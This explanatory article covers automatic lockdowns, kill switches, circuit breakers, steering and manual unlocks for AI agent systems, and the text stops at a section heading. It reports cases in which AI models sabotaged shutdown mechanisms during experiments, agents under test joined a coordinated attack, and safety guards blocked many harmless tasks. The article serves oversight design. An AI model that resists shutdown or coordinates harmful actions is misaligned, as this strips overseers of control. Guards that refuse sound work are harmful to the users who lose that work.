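# Automatic lockdown and manual unlock in AI agent systems: triggers, halts and their costs

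## What an automatic lockdown is and how it works

An automatic lockdown halts all agent execution in a software system when a preset condition is met, and the halt lasts until someone deliberately lifts it. An agent here is an AI model that uses software tools to act in several steps without a person approving each one. Businesses have begun to give agents work such as answering customers, changing code and paying out money, and a lockdown limits how far a fault in that work can spread before a person looks at it.

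A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that has to surround it. This program sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out what the reply asks for, sends back the result and repeats until the work is done. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request, not a decision. If the model writes that order 4471 should be refunded, no money moves until the surrounding software passes the request on. The control layer is the part of that software that passes, refuses or stops the agent's actions. Alongside it, a monitor (a program or a second model) watches the agents and reports anomalies, which are events outside expected behaviour.

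The control layer is the obvious place for a stop because it is conventional software. The law professor Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that revoking a password or cutting a connection there works regardless of the model's output.

The stop is automatic because agents act faster than people can watch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that the volume of agent activity strains human overseers, who tire and begin to accept whatever the machine proposes. People miss slow failures too. freeCodeCamp, a site for programmers, describes four agents that ran in a loop for eleven days and cost $47,000 before anyone saw the invoice, and a coding loop that used between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. It cites no source for either story, so the sums may be unreliable. Such losses are plausible, though, because an agent that retries a failed task rereads the record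 of all its earlier attempts, so each retry costs more than the last, and no error message appears. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, the Berkeley profile for managing the risks of agents recommends automated emergency shutdowns at set thresholds, with manual shutdown as a last resort.

### One lockdown from start to finish

Take an invented example. An online shop runs 20 agents that process customer refunds. Each agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy and calls a payment service. Any of three triggers, the conditions that start a lockdown, will stop all 20:

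- more than 3 anomalies in 20 minutes, counted over all the agents together;
- any integrity failure, meaning a failed check that code, settings, records and monitors are present and unaltered;
- a budget breach, here more than $100 a day in fees for models and tools (the refunds themselves do not count towards it).

On a Tuesday morning, the agents have used $31 of their budget and the monitor has reported nothing. Overnight, a database update started delivering prices in cents, which the agents read as dollars. At 10:02 the monitor flags a $4,500 refund for a pair of shoes as an anomaly. Similar refunds follow at 10:07, 10:11 and 10:15, and the fourth anomaly fires the trigger.

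The control layer now refuses every new action, even from agents that have made no mistake. A halt's scope can be one action, one session, one agent or, as here, the whole system. Joshi's rule is that no tool starts and no new request goes to a model after a proper stop. The software has to check for a halt before every tool start, because a tool can still start after the halt if the software checks only once per step. The halt order does not cancel in-flight actions, such as a refund already on its way to the payment service.

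Just after 10:22, the first anomaly is more than 20 minutes old, so the count drops to three and the trigger condition is no longer true, although nobody has repaired anything. If the halt ended then, the agents would go back to paying out a hundred times too much. The latch prevents this by keeping the halt in place after its trigger has gone, a principle familiar from the reset rules for industrial machines. A budget breach also needs the latch, because the day's spending returns to zero at midnight.

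In the next step, inspection, the person on duty reads the four reports, compares the refunds with the orders and finds the price field. This works only if the halt has left the evidence in place. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing economies of agents, includes a "Deterministic Freeze" that halts an agent at once and preserves its working memory for human examiners. The freeze is triggered if, for example, the agent makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task.

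At 11:40, with the price field repaired, a supervisor performs the manual unlock, in which an authorised person lifts the lockdown and records why. The restart begins with a query to the payment service, because a refund that was in flight at 10:15 may or may not have gone through. New refunds start only after this check. According to LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, resuming an interrupted run may repeat steps it had already completed. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) points out that such a step could be a payment. Joshi's solution is to mark any such call as having an unknown outcome and to check it before repeating it.

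Ugbomeh (2026), in *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers*, advises engineers to build this kind of control as a small state machine, that is, a fixed list of states and of the permitted moves between them. For the refund system the list could look like this:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | A trigger fires, or an authorised person orders a halt | Halting |
| Halting | The control layer refuses all new actions and has listed those in flight | Locked |
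| Locked | The trigger clears, the computer reboots, or an agent asks to resume | Locked |
| Locked | An authorised person unlocks and records a reason | Restarting |
| Restarting | Every check passes | Running |
| Restarting | A check fails or a trigger fires | Locked |
| Any state | The control layer cannot read the lock state | Locked |

The system forbids any move that is not in the table, including one straight from Locked to Running. Inspection happens in the Locked state and changes nothing by itself, so a person can spend ten minutes or two days on it.

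If an automatic test replaces the human unlock, the same system recovers on its own. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a corrupted feed of sanctions data triggers a freeze at 09:15:03. Software traces the fault to one data source by 09:17:44, checks that source, rolls the work back and finishes rerunning it by 09:21:09. These times are not measurements, but they illustrate the appeal of faster recovery, which takes about six minutes here compared with 85 for the refund shop.

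### Four rules for the lock

The lock state is a small record of whether the system is locked, since when, and why. It should be kept outside the agents. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* places the switch in a separate layer outside the model's reasoning loop, and Ugbomeh also keeps it out of the prompt, the text that the model receives. In the prompt, "you are locked" would be one more sentence for the model to process. Also, if twenty agents each kept a copy of the record, the copies could differ, whereas the control layer can read a single record before every action.

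Moving the record doesn't help if an agent's credentials still let it write there, so under a second rule no agent can change the lock state. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above the user's messages. These situations were contrived. Perez notes that no real-world rates exist and that resistance to shutdown was among the rarer faults in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, at roughly 16%. The rule is worth having even if deliberate resistance is very rare, because an agent told to tidy up old files could delete a lock file by accident. Joshi suggests a simple test, which is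 to try changing the settings once with a person's credential and once with an agent's. Only the first attempt should succeed.

The lock state also has to survive a reboot. Many operators would first try restarting a stuck program, and if the lock exists only in working memory, a restart removes it without recording who unlocked the system or why. Mastouri and colleagues examined 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph and found 265 that had to keep some state between requests. Of these, 99 (37.4%) lost it when the process restarted, and 110 (41.5%) lost it when the platform replaced the container, the disposable package in which the software runs, as happens in a routine update. The study covered conversations, paused runs and memories rather than locks, so it doesn't measure how often lockdowns are lost, but a lock stored in the same place would be lost in the same way.

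Finally, if the system cannot read the lock state, it treats the agent as locked. Otherwise a crashed database or broken network link would disable the lockdown, possibly during the kind of incident it is meant for. TechTarget likewise recommends that an agent switch to a locked, blocked or limited mode when it loses contact with the control software. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault can stop all refunds.

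This last rule is an example of failing closed, which means that the control layer refuses an action it cannot check. Failing open means letting the action through. Joshi describes a harness that fails closed by refusing to start a run with a spending cap if the model's price is unknown. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the built-in controls of several agent frameworks, reports that CrewAI fails open on some errors in the check before a tool call, so the call goes ahead unchecked.

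### When stopping is not the safe state

A design is fail-safe if a fault leaves the system in the state judged least harmful. People easily assume that state is "stopped", which is mostly right for the refund agents, so for them failing closed is also fail-safe. A late refund annoys a customer, but the shop can pay it the next day, while $4,500 sent to a stranger may never come back.

Suppose an agent sets the speed of the pumps that cool a vaccine store. If the control layer refuses all the agent's commands on a hot afternoon, the pumps stay at the speed set for the cooler morning, and the vaccines spoil. This lockdown fails closed but is still unsafe. In the least harmful state, the agent is stopped but the cooling continues, for example because a simple thermostat takes over at the moment of the halt.

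The pumps are invented, but process plants have long had the same problem. Perez explains that in a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators feared. Plants therefore shut down in a set order, and machinery standards distinguish cutting power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. The EU AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act doesn't define a safe state. Designers of a lockdown have to define it for each system before any trigger fires.

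### What a lockdown is not

Automatic lockdown can be confused with ChatGPT's "Lockdown Mode", an optional setting that limits or switches off connected features, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains.

A timeout ends one call or run at a deadline, but the next run can start with the same fault. Some frameworks offer little more than timeouts. *Airlock*, for example, lists no stop or cancel command for CrewAI, only limits on time and on the number of iterations.

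Per-action approval holds back a single action while the other agents carry on. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes such pauses as a guarantee that nothing sensitive proceeds until the person's decision or the deadline settles the request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) presents a gateway for agents that administer server clusters. The gateway shows a person the exact request and a preview of its effect, ties the approval to a digital fingerprint of that request, and lets the approval expire, so the agent cannot use it as permission for another action. A person who approves a refund this way decides only whether that refund should go out, not whether the refund system as a whole is fit to run.

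A manual kill switch can stop as much as an automatic lockdown, but a person has to trigger it. Perez cites aviation research in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required it every time. A circuit breaker, a software switch that blocks calls after repeated failures, starts without a person, but it usually also tests automatically whether to allow calls again.

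### Two views of the same halt

On one view, the whole system should stop when a trigger fires and stay stopped until a person has investigated the cause and unlocked it. On the other, a halt should cover only the action, session or agent at fault and end automatically once tests pass. Some proposals combine the two. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would scale automatic halts from limits on individual agents up to a pause of all non-essential activity, and would let full operation resume once the anomaly has been classified and, where necessary, contained. The views differ on four questions. The first is whether the triggers are reliable, since they can cause a halt when nothing is wrong (a false halt) or fail to cause one when something is (a missed halt). The second is whether a halt order actually stops the agents, including actions already in progress. The third is what a person at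 the unlock adds to an automatic test. The fourth is how much a halt reduces availability, the share of time in which the system can do its work.

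## The case for halting everything until a person unlocks it

At 10:15 in the refund shop, just after the fourth anomaly, the person on duty knows that three different agents have issued four refunds that were far too large. A customer may have found a wording that tricks the agents into overpaying, someone may have altered the refund policy that the agents read, or the price data may be wrong, which is the actual cause. Each explanation calls for a different narrow stop: blocking one customer, restoring one file, or holding every refund that depends on a price. Nobody can yet tell which explanation is right, and the wrong choice lets the overpayments continue. The argument for a full halt is that a serious trigger shows that something has gone wrong but not how far it reaches, so the operator should stop everything first and find out how far it reaches afterwards.

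No operator is ever certain that all its agents are sound, so that uncertainty alone can't justify halting everything. For the argument to hold, agents must also be able to do harm faster than people can investigate it. Some of that harm must be permanent, while the operator can usually make up the time lost to a halt. Agents must also affect one another, so that stopping only the one that misbehaved may leave problems in others.

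A small calculation shows how these premises work together. Halting everything is better than a narrow stop if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the trouble continues outside the narrow stop, H is the harm it would do there before the inquiry ends, and C is the extra cost of stopping everything for that time. In the shop, the four bad refunds came a little over four minutes apart. At that pace about twenty more would go out in the 85 minutes before the unlock, and at $4,500 each H comes to nearly $90,000. Suppose that delaying all refunds until 11:40 costs the shop $2,000 in complaints and extra work. The full halt is then worth it as soon as p is above roughly 2%. The supervisor doesn't have to believe that the trouble has spread, only to be unable to rule it out.

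The result depends heavily on harm being permanent. If the shop could recover every overpayment with a phone call to the bank, H would shrink to the cost of some paperwork, and a narrow stop would be enough. The result also depends on how quickly the bad refunds happen. If the agents made one a week, the supervisor could investigate while they kept working.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The speed premise has a well-documented test case, although it involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, flooded the market with orders that no customer had placed. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case brought by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted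 nor denied the findings.

Knight's automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In the days before 1 August, Knight's technicians installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still present on the eighth server. An earlier change had cut that function off from the count of shares already traded, so it kept sending orders for requests that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion in shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion's worth. It lost over $460 million on them. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

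From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight's staff, each naming the router and an error in the old function. Nobody had acted on them when the market opened at 9:30. Under the refund shop's rule, four such messages within 20 minutes would have locked the system well before the opening, if the monitor had counted them as anomalies. It might not have, because Knight had never designed these e-mails as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them.

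After the opening, senior staff did see a large position building up in one account. Knight had given that account a limit of $2 million, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or almost $150 million a minute. At that average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. No person could have reacted in time, while an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss. (A limit that low might also have stopped the router on ordinary busy mornings.)

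Knight's attempts at repair support the unknown-state argument even more strongly. The staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to run the old function as well. Stopping the one faulty server would have been enough, but the staff blamed the new code on the other seven. If they had chosen a narrow stop based on their best guess, they would have switched off seven healthy servers and left the faulty one connected. Disconnecting the whole router would have required no diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight lacked the clear guidance it needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

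The Knight case supports an automatic stop wide enough to cover faults nobody has diagnosed yet. It is weaker evidence for the manual unlock, because Knight had no halt to lift. An earlier error at the firm is better evidence for that. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the settings of that one system and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for guarding only against the same problem happening again. An automatic test that decides whether to restart has a similar weakness, because its designers write it in advance for the faults they can think of. Defenders of the full halt argue that a serious trigger probably means a fault nobody thought of, so a person should look before anything runs again.

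### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

At Knight, people spread the fault from one server to the others. Agents can also draw one another into harmful behavior. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined one attack. Stopping only the first agent a monitor caught would have left hundreds running. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the episode doesn't show how often ordinary business agents act together. The 20 refund agents can all go wrong without acting together, because they read the same price database and one bad field misleads them all. These cases support halting every agent that can reach the others or shares their data, but they give no reason to stop the shop's unrelated systems.

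OpenAI's response came close to the halt-first view. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company immediately paused any frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed workloads one at a time, resuming each only when it judged this safe. It gave safety research high priority in deciding what to resume, and a significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

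According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the pause was the first time the company had stopped parts of its development over safety. Work on customer products continued, so even this pause covered only one class of work. Managers, rather than a preset trigger, started it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a standing rule for later alarms. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

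OpenAI's rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue. At most companies, work continues after an alarm until somebody shows that there is a fault. Both approaches stop the work when a fault is proven and let it continue when the alarm is proven false. They differ when the evidence is still unclear after half an hour of investigation, as it was for Knight's staff that morning. Under OpenAI's rule, the team no longer has to estimate p in the inequality above, but it must stop work unless it can show that the danger is absent.

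A full lockdown is stricter still, because it stops the agents before anyone investigates. OpenAI's teams investigate while the activity continues, and the company only aims to issue its alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass between the first sign and the pause, which is longer than the 45 minutes Knight's disaster took. The 30-minute rule also leaves the pause to people, who may hesitate, and the announcement sets no condition for resuming.

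OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August, it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. These rules cover OpenAI's own research, so a shop that built refund agents on an OpenAI model would have to write its own.

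OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run, although this varies considerably between workloads. If the monitored runs cost $1 million, monitoring them would cost about another $200,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. The 20% covers only the detection of problems, which runs even when there are none, and doesn't include delays from any pause.

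### What the law requires

Since 2011, the rule that Knight broke has required stockbrokers to have controls that automatically block orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under this rule. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US bills on switching off AI contain an equivalent requirement for agents.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article requires this manual stop but doesn't require the system to halt automatically at a threshold. The system must stop in a safe state, but the article sets out no procedure for restarting it.

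Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the article lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this. They must also withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, with measures to detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate. An automatic lockdown could help a provider meet these duties, but so could a backup system that takes over without a halt. Article 15 doesn't mention manual unlocking either.

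Neither article's duties apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Refund agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case.

In the United States, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The US House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu justifies it by the move from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, including financial transactions. In the draft that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, the bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security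 would require them to maintain the technical ability to

- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the whole system down.

After certain incidents, the Secretary could order a company to use these powers, in proportion to the danger. These include unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

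Under the draft, a government official, rather than an automatic trigger, decides that an incident has happened and issues the order. The appeal rules work almost like a latch. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can then go to court. The draft has no restart procedure, and it doesn't specify what the company would have to repair or show before switching the system back on.

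The bill's support for full halts is also qualified. It directs the Secretary to consider a graduated scheme, from slowing a model down or disabling one capability to moving the work to a backup or an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked him. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. In these accounts, neither sponsor mentions automatic triggers or conditions for a restart.

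Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with the everyday control of agents. The bill, introduced on 15 September, would have the US standards institute NIST develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

None of these bills is law or likely to become law soon. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the elections. For now, the refund shop's three triggers and manual unlock are voluntary.

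### Is stopping cheap and safe?

The weakest premise concerns C, the cost of the halt. The calculation for the refund shop clearly favoured halting because C was small. Customers received their refunds after waiting 85 minutes. In many other systems, C is larger. When Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. If such software stops, the pharmacist has to delay medicines or hand them out without the usual check, and either could hurt a patient. Both sides of the inequality then include possible harm to patients, so uncertainty about the fault is no longer a reason to stop.

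IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* likewise warns that a shutdown can disrupt critical services, and adds that it is often unclear whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to order it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly becomes unavailable, the work built around it could break down overnight, especially if the switch works "too aggressively or without clear standards". If the refund shop's supplier shut down its model because of an incident elsewhere, all 20 agents would stop, even though nothing was wrong with the refunds.

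A halt also leaves earlier actions in place. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had to get out of billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Marlin, a critic of the Kill Switch Act, argues in Computer Weekly that in a cyberattack, killing a rogue agent does nothing about the foothold it may already have gained in someone's network. The halt also may not work. An automatic stop failed at OpenAI in September 2026, and ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

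Marlin also complains that nobody has defined what happens "when a false alarm takes down something critical". False alarms change the calculation even when the halt takes down nothing critical, because the operator pays C at every halt but avoids H only when the trouble is real and wider than a narrow stop would catch. Suppose one trigger in a hundred at the refund shop signals trouble of that kind. Each full halt then costs $2,000 and prevents about $900 of harm on average.

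## The case for narrow stops and automatic recovery

The full halt at the refund shop lost money on average because 99 out of 100 triggers were false or concerned trouble that a smaller stop would have contained. Supporters of narrow stops argue that most faults are local, like one agent stuck on one customer's message, or clear up without help, like a payment service that is overloaded for a few minutes. A wide halt for such a fault also stops healthy agents, and waiting for a person to unlock them often makes the halt last longer than the fault.

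Suppose one refund agent receives a message with a damaged attachment, fails to open it and keeps trying, and the monitor reports four anomalies in six minutes. Under the shop's rule, all 20 agents stop. If the unlock takes 85 minutes, as it did on the Tuesday, the shop loses 1,700 minutes of agents' work. Pausing only that agent for five minutes would lose five minutes of work. If the long halt costs $2,000, the short pause costs about $6 at the same rate, which is worth spending even for a one in 750 chance of preventing a $4,500 overpayment. The shop can therefore stop one agent on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop them all.

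Stops that disrupt less work may also change how people behave. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells a kill switch for agents, argues that operators hesitate to trigger an emergency stop when the signal is ambiguous, and that minor incidents become expensive while they wait. According to the Finnish news site ETN, the security company Check Point warns that safeguards which interrupt work too readily can lead users to bypass them. In the shop, a supervisor might start unlocking without reading the reports, or a manager might raise the limit from 3 anomalies to 30. Both companies sell alternatives to a full halt, and their claims are arguments rather than measurements.

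The premise that most faults are local comes from experience with ordinary software. It didn't hold for the shop's price fault.

### How a circuit breaker recovers by itself

Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker among programmers in *Release It!* (2007), a book about keeping software running in daily use. He was concerned with programs that go on calling a service that has stopped answering. The calls wait for replies, the waiting calls pile up, and soon the calling program fails too. A circuit breaker sits between the two and has three states, with names borrowed from electrical switches:

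1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
2. **Open.** When the count reaches a limit, say three, the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the service. The caller doesn't have to wait, and the service gets time to recover.
3. **Half-open.** After a waiting time, say five minutes, the breaker lets one test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and the count returns to zero. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait starts over.

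Say the payment service crashes at 2:00 and comes back at 2:07. Three refunds fail by 2:01, and the breaker opens. The test call at 2:06 fails, but the one at 2:11 succeeds, and refunds resume without anyone intervening, four minutes after the service recovered.

The breaker handles this fault well because the payment service reports its own failure and a failed call pays out nothing. With the price fault, the service pays out a $4,500 refund for a $45 pair of shoes without any error, so an ordinary breaker would count the four bad refunds as successes. The shop would have to make the breaker count the monitor's anomalies instead.

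The breaker would also need a better test call, since a refund can go through and still be wrong. The control layer could have the agent calculate the refund for a sample order, without sending any money. If the correct refund is $45 and the agent answers $4,500, it fails and the breaker stays open. This test works only because its designer thought to check amounts, and defenders of the manual unlock point to that dependence as a weakness.

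### Stopping one agent instead of twenty

A circuit breaker normally guards one connection, but the operator of an agent system also has to choose how much to stop. MuleSoft offers four sizes of stop. An operator can halt a single request when one call went wrong, a session when a conversation has gone wrong, or an agent when its behaviour is faulty throughout. In an emergency, the operator can halt a whole tenant, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes as an entire company account. In the refund shop, these stops would mean refusing one refund, ending one customer's conversation, stopping one agent, or stopping all 20.

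Under the procedure in MuleSoft's product manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, software flags suspicious agents, a person reviews the flags before any quarantine, and a quarantined agent stays blocked until a person restores its access. A mistaken quarantine therefore lasts until somebody notices the mistake. MuleSoft claims that a false alarm interrupts an agent for a few seconds, because a single restore command returns it to the exact state it was in before the freeze, but that figure looks optimistic given the procedure. The manual gives steps for quarantining an agent but none for the other three sizes of stop.

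Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, automates the stop. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a fixed sequence once an anomaly passes a set severity:

1. Software copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. It attaches a rule to the agent's role that denies every permission, while keeping the role itself as evidence.
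3. It broadcasts a quarantine notice to every workflow that depends on the agent.

AWS warns against merely stopping the agent's program, because the agent could then restart with the same identity and permissions. But copying first lets the agent keep its permissions until the copy is complete. A ten-second delay would rarely matter in the refund shop, where a bad refund went out about every four minutes, but Knight's router was building up some $25 million in positions in that time.

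When the notice arrives, circuit breakers in the dependent workflows switch to a fallback path so that work can continue. The shop could pass the quarantined agent's customers to a clerk. Another agent would be a poor fallback for the price fault because it reads the same database.

AWS also recommends that more than one person authorise the return of a quarantined agent. This requirement applies only to restoring the agent, so software or a single responder can start a quarantine. The guidance combines a narrow, automatic stop with a stricter restart than the refund shop's, which needs only one supervisor.

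*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the proposed design for agents that administer server clusters, adapts the circuit breaker to agents' repair work. In one scenario, an agent keeps restarting a program that fails because of a fault in a separate database, and each restart makes the incident worse. The breaker opens and hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals by the policy rules, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. The last condition depends on the result of the agent's work, so it can catch a command that ran without an error but repaired nothing. The paper describes such loops as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker, but it reports no measurements of how well the breaker stops them.

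| Design | What stops | What starts the stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nygard's circuit breaker | Calls to one service | A count of failures | A successful test call |
| MuleSoft | A request, session, agent or tenant | A person | A person |
| AWS | One agent | A severe anomaly, or a person | More than one person |
| *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | An agent's repair work | Failed repairs, policy refusals or no improvement | A person takes over the incident |

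Only Nygard's breaker restarts without a person. The three designs made for agents use narrow stops but require a person for the restart, which suggests that automatic recovery is harder to defend than narrow stops.

Some products have automatic narrow stops. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes software that disables an agent when the same record triggers it too many times in one day, since each run costs the customer money. But such stops seem to be uncommon. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 11% said their systems automatically block an agent that exceeds its task. Another 38% said their systems hold the action until someone approves it, and 24% said theirs only record it.

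To make a narrow stop, operators also have to identify the faulty agent. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*) that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Knight's staff had this problem when they changed seven healthy servers and left the faulty one running. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised IT Brew's readers to divide their agents into small, separately controlled groups, which makes it less important to identify the exact agent at fault. However, the groups have to be based on what the agents share. If the shop grouped its agents by customer region, the price fault would affect every group. If it grouped actions by the data they rely on, it could hold every refund that uses the price field and let the agents keep answering delivery questions.

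### Offering the agent a safe alternative

Steering is narrower still, because the control layer blocks only one action and gives the agent a permitted alternative. Suppose the shop has a rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid. When an agent requests a $4,500 refund, the control layer blocks it and returns a suggestion to look up the original payment. The agent finds that the customer paid $45 and requests that amount, and the customer gets the right refund without a halt.

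*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) contains a template for such a message. It tells the agent that a guard has flagged its action, includes the guard's feedback, and lets the agent either refuse the request, if nothing would make it safe, or propose a revised action. The guard then checks the revision too.

Check Point tested steering in its own research. According to ETN, software compares each action an agent plans with its original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe alternative. Offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguard. ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiment took place in a research setting and did not measure a commercial product's performance. Check Point has a commercial interest in the result.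 Its product for agents includes a detector for tool calls that don't fit the user's request, according to Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026).

The company thinks software should immediately stop an agent that an attacker has taken over. It proposes steering for agents that pursue their task too single-mindedly, which it considers much more common. But a control layer often can't tell from the first bad action which of the two it is dealing with, as with the shop's four refunds.

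Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), who have no product in this market, found a similar benefit in *Environment Steering*. Their system logged an agent's activity to database tables, traced how data moved between steps, and checked these movements against written policies while the agent worked. After a violation, it gave the agent feedback specific to the policy and the situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes attacks on agents, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence.

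The gains in *RAIL Guard* (2026) were smaller. The rate of unsafe tool calls fell from 10.6% to 7.1% across its test conditions, which had 1,600 runs each, and agents completed 34% to 38% of their legitimate tasks in every condition. In 31 plans revised after a warning, no agent tried a different unsafe action. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Feedback doesn't always enable an agent to finish its task. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard whose rules its designers had verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Across six fields of work, the guard and its feedback reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%, but also reduced that of harmless tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%. Agents completed no harmless tasks in travel, finance and law, and 29% in customer service, the field closest to the refund shop. Few of these losses came from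 failing closed. Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents solved without the guard but failed with it, only 103 first ran into a fail-closed check. A guard that refuses too many sound actions can therefore prevent as much work as a halt, even though each refusal is as narrow as possible.

### Five-minute halts on the stock exchange

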